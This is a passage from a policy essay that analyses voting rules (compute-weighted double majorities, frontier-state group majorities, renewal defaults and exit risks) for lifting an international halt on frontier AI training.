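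|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, no cap | 72%, 10%, 18% | Yes | No | No |
| 60%, no state above 40% | 40%, 21%, 39% | No | No | No |
| 60%, no state above 25% | 25%, 25%, 50% | No | No | Yes |
| 75%, no cap | 72%, 10%, 18% | Yes | No | No |
| 91%, no cap | 72%, 10%, 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 75%, US counted as equal to China | 26%, 26%, 47% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A cap removes the American veto without giving China one. A higher threshold keeps the American veto and gives China one only if it exceeds 90 percent. At that level, a few medium-sized holders with more than 9 percent between them could also keep the halt in place.

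Only the last row gives both powers a veto at a threshold that looks reasonable, and the margin is thin. If the American share stays at 72 percent, China loses its veto once its share falls below 9.3 percent. Banyan Hill describes Epoch's figure for China as less than 10 percent, so China could lack a veto from the day the rule took effect. If the ratio of 16 to 1 is right, China would fall far short of the share it needs.

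Forecasts of future compute shares leave the question open. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes China will have about 15 percent of world compute by 2031, which would restore its veto in the last row. But the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expects the United States to have 80 percent of global computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). The United States could then meet a 75 percent threshold alone, whereas today it would need at least one partner.

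A cap also creates a reason to move chips abroad, because compute above the cap adds no weight at home but counts in full in an ally's data centre. Under the 25 percent cap, for example, the United States can't block alone. If American companies moved 10 percent of the world's compute to a friendly state that had none, the United States would still have 25 percent of the weight, that state would have 20 percent, and together they could block. China's weight would fall from 25 to 20 percent although it had lost no chips.

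### Group majorities with two, four or five frontier states

If the Multilateral Fund's rule applied to all 193 member states, lifting the halt would require the votes of two-thirds of them, including a majority in each of two groups. Two-thirds is 129 votes, so any 65 states could block the proposal.

With the United States and China as the only frontier states, a majority of their group means both of them, so each has a veto however much compute it holds. No plausible compute weighting gives China a secure veto. The other 191 states hardly need their own group test, because even with both frontier states in favour, a proposal needs 127 of their votes to reach two-thirds overall, and a majority of their group is only 96.

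The group test would matter more in a small council with equal seats for each group, as in the Fund, but there are too few frontier states to fill one. A council with two seats for each group would need three votes for a two-thirds majority and two votes from each group for the group majorities, so all four members would have to agree to lift the halt. Either non-frontier member could then keep the halt in place on behalf of 191 states that might not agree with each other.

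The result changes as soon as the frontier group grows. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable test of who belongs, which is whether a developer headquartered in the country has trained a general-purpose model at the frontier. The paper takes its frontier threshold, 10²⁶ operations, from California's Senate Bill 53. By the paper's reading, only the United States and China host such developers. France (home of Mistral AI) and Canada (home of Cohere) are boundary cases whose developers fall below the threshold on estimated compute.

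A slightly lower threshold would include France and Canada. Britain might be a fifth member, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, although an American company owns DeepMind.

| Frontier group | Votes needed in the group | Can the US or China block alone? | Can they block together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China | 2 of 2 | Yes | Yes |
| US, China and France | 2 of 3 | No | Yes |
| US, China, France and Canada | 3 of 4 | No | Yes |
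| US, China, France, Canada and Britain | 3 of 5 | No | No |

Adding one member to a group of two would remove both the United States' and China's vetoes. In a group of five, France, Canada and Britain could win the frontier vote even if the United States and China, which together have more than four-fifths of the compute, both objected. More plausibly, the United States would outvote China with the support of two of its three allies. China would therefore have good reason to insist on a group of two, and the United States to ask for a larger one.

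Smaller states would have their own interest in where the line between the groups falls. France would have one of 191 votes in the non-frontier group, but one of four if it joined the frontier group. A government that expected a halt could pay for a single large training run to qualify for the frontier group before the treaty was signed. Once the halt began, no country could qualify this way without breaking it, so the groups would stay the same unless members reclassified a country, which has caused disputes under the Montreal Protocol.

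A test based on hosting chips would produce yet another group of countries. A former American official told ChinaTalk that Singapore ranked third in the world for AI chip imports relative to the size of its economy, Malaysia fourth, Thailand fifth and Indonesia eighth. Some of that capacity serves Chinese companies. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates what a country's companies do from what happens on its territory, and warns that neither alone establishes government control. It counts nine positions in the AI supply chain held by Swiss companies but only one on Swiss territory, compared with one held by Vietnamese companies and four on Vietnamese territory.

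### Why non-frontier states should have a say

Either rule would let a large minority of non-frontier states keep the halt in place. The main argument for giving them this power is that they would share the danger. Schwab and colleagues write that a few developers make the most consequential decisions about general-purpose models, while the risks fall on the whole world. Each non-frontier state has to govern models built elsewhere by companies that, in Schwab and colleagues' words, "it cannot license or tax".

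Their survey of twenty jurisdictions suggests that national law is a weak substitute for a vote. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and outside the European Union, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated. A non-frontier government that opposed ending a halt could regulate how people used the new models in its own territory, but it could do little about how foreign companies trained them.

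Existing negotiations don't fill the gap either. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in negotiating its 2024 convention on AI, and that none was African. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), Okolo and Raji argue that Western governments and companies dominate the rules and often sideline the priorities of countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. They call for these countries to participate meaningfully. The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, takes a similar position in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), but on the grounds that no country can escape the risks and few can control them alone. It proposes a framework centred on the United Nations.

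In the opinion essay *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) argues that the world outside the United States and China has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. According to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), the essay concludes that the billions of people outside those two countries deserve a say.

All this makes a good case for a say in the decision, but not necessarily for a veto. A right to speak, to see the safety evidence or to delay the decision would also be participation. The argument from shared danger supports a veto most strongly when the possible harm is severe and irreversible, because compensation afterwards would then be worth little.

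It is also unclear whether non-frontier states would use a veto to prolong the halt. Schwab and colleagues note that much of these countries' AI policy aims to secure a fair share of the benefits, and that many governments find this the more pressing question. A country hoping for better medicines or cheaper software might vote to resume early, particularly if a frontier state promised it access. Counting states is also a rough way to represent people, since India and Tuvalu would each have one vote.

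Anton Leicht, a researcher whom Schwab and colleagues discuss at length, doubts that such states can constrain frontier development. He argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control of its own AI development as a strategic necessity, and that other countries should concentrate on how people use the models. If he is right, the United States would not accept a halt on these terms. His objection has less force if the United States has already accepted a halt, because the question is then what the other countries should receive for giving up their own chance to train frontier models.

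### A veto that only keeps the halt going

The power to block a vote on lifting the halt is a power to prolong it, which only some states would want. Under either rule, a non-frontier state that fears an early restart can block one if it finds enough allies: 77 under the double majority or 64 under the group rule.

The same veto doesn't help a frontier state that wants to resume training. Under the double majority, the United States could block any proposal to lift the halt, but to resume lawfully it would need the support of 115 other states. Under the group rule, with two frontier members, it would need China and 127 others. The veto protects the states with most of the chips from having the halt lifted against their will, which they are less likely than other states to fear.

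A frontier state would value the veto if it feared a rival's restart more than it wanted its own. China, with perhaps a seventh of the American compute, is the obvious candidate. The double majority gives a veto to the United States, which would start any new race ahead, but not to China. The clearest advantage of the group rule with two members is that it treats both states equally.

### A halt that ends unless members renew it

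If the halt instead lapsed after three years unless its members renewed it by the same majorities, any group of members that could have blocked a vote to lift the halt could end it by blocking renewal.

| Who refuses | Halt continues unless lifted | Halt lapses unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Double majority: the US alone | Keeps the halt | Ends the halt |
| Double majority: China alone | Decides nothing | Decides nothing |
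| Double majority: any 78 states | Keep the halt | End the halt |
| Two frontier members: the US or China alone | Keeps the halt | Ends the halt |
| Two frontier members: any 65 states | Keep the halt | End the halt |

Under the double majority, the United States could now end the halt against the wishes of all 192 other members. The non-frontier states could use their votes to end the halt sooner, but not to extend it without American consent. Under the group rule, with the United States and China as the two frontier members, either could end the halt for everyone.

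With five frontier members, a renewal would fail if three of them refused. One great power could no longer end the halt alone, but it could do so with two of the three smaller members. It might also leave rather than wait for them.

Each renewal is also another chance for the halt to end. A halt with three-year terms would need four renewals to last fifteen years. If each had a 90 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, the halt would have a 66 percent chance of lasting that long. Some renewals might fail because one side had tied the vote to a dispute about something else, such as money or sanctions.

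The default therefore matters more than which of the two rules members choose. States that fear a restart will want the halt to continue until a vote ends it, and states that expect to want a restart will ask for an expiry date. A long first term would be a temporary compromise. Members could also agree in advance that the default depends on an expert finding, as it does for seabed mining, but they would then argue over the experts.

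Another compromise would be to triple the training limit when a renewal vote fails, instead of removing it. Starting from 10²⁴ operations, the limit in one of the published drafts, four failed renewals over twelve years would raise it to about 8 × 10²⁵, which is still below the threshold in the California law. A frontier state would be sure of a gradual increase, and the others would have time to study each step. But a state that wanted to resume would never vote for renewal, so the limit would rise every time. Better training methods would also let developers get more capability from each increase.

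### Deadlock

Both rules could leave members unable to act. Under the GEF's rule, not voting has the same effect as voting against. If 40 of the 193 states didn't vote, lifting the halt would need votes from 116 of the remaining 153, or 76 percent. A halt could stay in place after the reasons for it had ended because too few governments voted.

Supporters of a halt can reply that this is tolerable while nobody knows whether training is safe. That reply is weaker when members need to tighten the halt, because the same majority requirements would then make it hard to change a limit that had become too loose. An easier voting rule for tightening would help less than it seems, because in a group of two frontier states even a simple majority requires both votes.

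A schedule in the original treaty would avoid some of these votes. Members could agree at the start that the limit would fall each year, to keep pace with better training methods, unless they voted otherwise. But they would have to agree to the schedule before knowing how much restrictions on AI research would slow those improvements, and a limit that fell too fast would start to cover ordinary software.

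### Exit by the strongest member

An outvoted frontier state might leave, as Japan left the whaling commission. Leaving would be practically easy for the United States, because most of the chips are already on its territory. The temptation would be greatest when the rule had blocked a proposal, after a majority of states had agreed to lift the halt but the proposal had fallen short of 116.

If the United States left and the remaining members removed its compute from the total, China would have 36 percent of the rest, still too little to block a vote alone. The other states would have 64 percent, enough to pass the compute test without China. If members kept American compute in the total, they could never reach the 60 percent needed to lift the halt, so it would continue to bind them but not the United States.

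Sanctions, chip controls and the prospect of what others would do next might prevent this, but a voting rule can't. An 80,000 Hours article puts China's best models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, so by leaving, the United States would restart a race against a close rival. But the article also argues that China keeps up only with American help, including American chips. An American government that believed it could cut off that help might think the race worth restarting.

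### Votes for sale

Votes on whaling suggest that small states may vote with their aid donors, although the evidence falls short of proof. A second count should make it harder to buy a decision, since the buyer has to win both. But it doesn't protect against the buyer that matters most, the United States, which has already won the compute count with 72 percent and needs only the votes of states.

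The buyer could offer chip export licences instead of money. ChinaTalk reports that in November 2026 the American government began to require licences for advanced AI chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies also need a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small amount of capacity to Chinese companies, and officials grant this licence case by case, without stated criteria. The rule has nothing to do with votes on a halt, but a government with this power could reward or punish a voter without anyone being able to prove it.

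Buying a refusal would be cheaper than buying approval. If 120 states favoured lifting the halt, an opponent would have to buy only five of their votes to block it. A secret ballot would make it harder for a buyer to check that a government had voted as agreed. A serious drawback is that it would also stop citizens from finding out how their government had voted on a matter that might affect their safety. The group rule helps a little by raising the number of states needed from 116 to 129, and with two frontier members it also requires the United States to persuade China, which would be much harder to buy.

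### Weights that reward holding more chips

If each state's votes depended on its current compute, states would have a reason to keep buying chips during the halt. The halt would stop large training runs, but states could still buy chips to run existing models. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

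At that rate, a state that stopped buying chips would quickly lose voting weight. If the United States added no compute while the compute of all other states grew 3.3-fold a year, its share would fall below 60 percent in about five months and below 40 percent, losing its veto, in about fourteen. The example is unrealistic, since the other states depend heavily on American chip designs, but it shows how strong the incentive to keep buying would be. More chips would also make the halt easier to break.

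Using shares from a fixed year removes the incentive after that year but strengthens it beforehand, and it preserves the 72 percent for as long as the halt lasts. A treaty could use another measure, but the obvious one, compute used to train leading models, is even more lopsided. Poleg finds in a chart of this compute that the United States and China account for nearly all of it, which would leave the other states with almost no weight in the second count.

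Votes based on AI compute would also depend on whether compute is counted by owner or by location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The votes for these companies' data centres in Malaysia would go to the United States if compute were counted by owner, and to Malaysia if it were counted by location. Counting by location would also let the companies decide which government gained votes each time they chose a building site.

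### Money and danger

The GEF gives donors weight because it spends their money, and that justification doesn't extend to compute. A state with more AI chips could create more danger if the halt ended, and it would be odd to give a state more say over a risk because it could impose more of it. The best defence of compute weights is practical, since a halt fails if the states with the chips won't obey it. That supports giving those states enough influence to keep them in the agreement, which the group rule can do without measuring anybody's chips.

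Grants are also easy to divide, and members lose only some money if a project goes badly. A halt can be lifted in parts only up to a point. Members could raise the limit in steps, or permit one training run under inspection and refuse the next if the first went wrong. Two-majority rules would suit these partial decisions better than a single vote to end the halt, because each side would have something to offer and there would be another vote later.

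This depends on people surviving the first mistake and noticing it. A fund can stop paying for a bad project, but a later vote cannot recall a dangerous AI model that someone has already copied.
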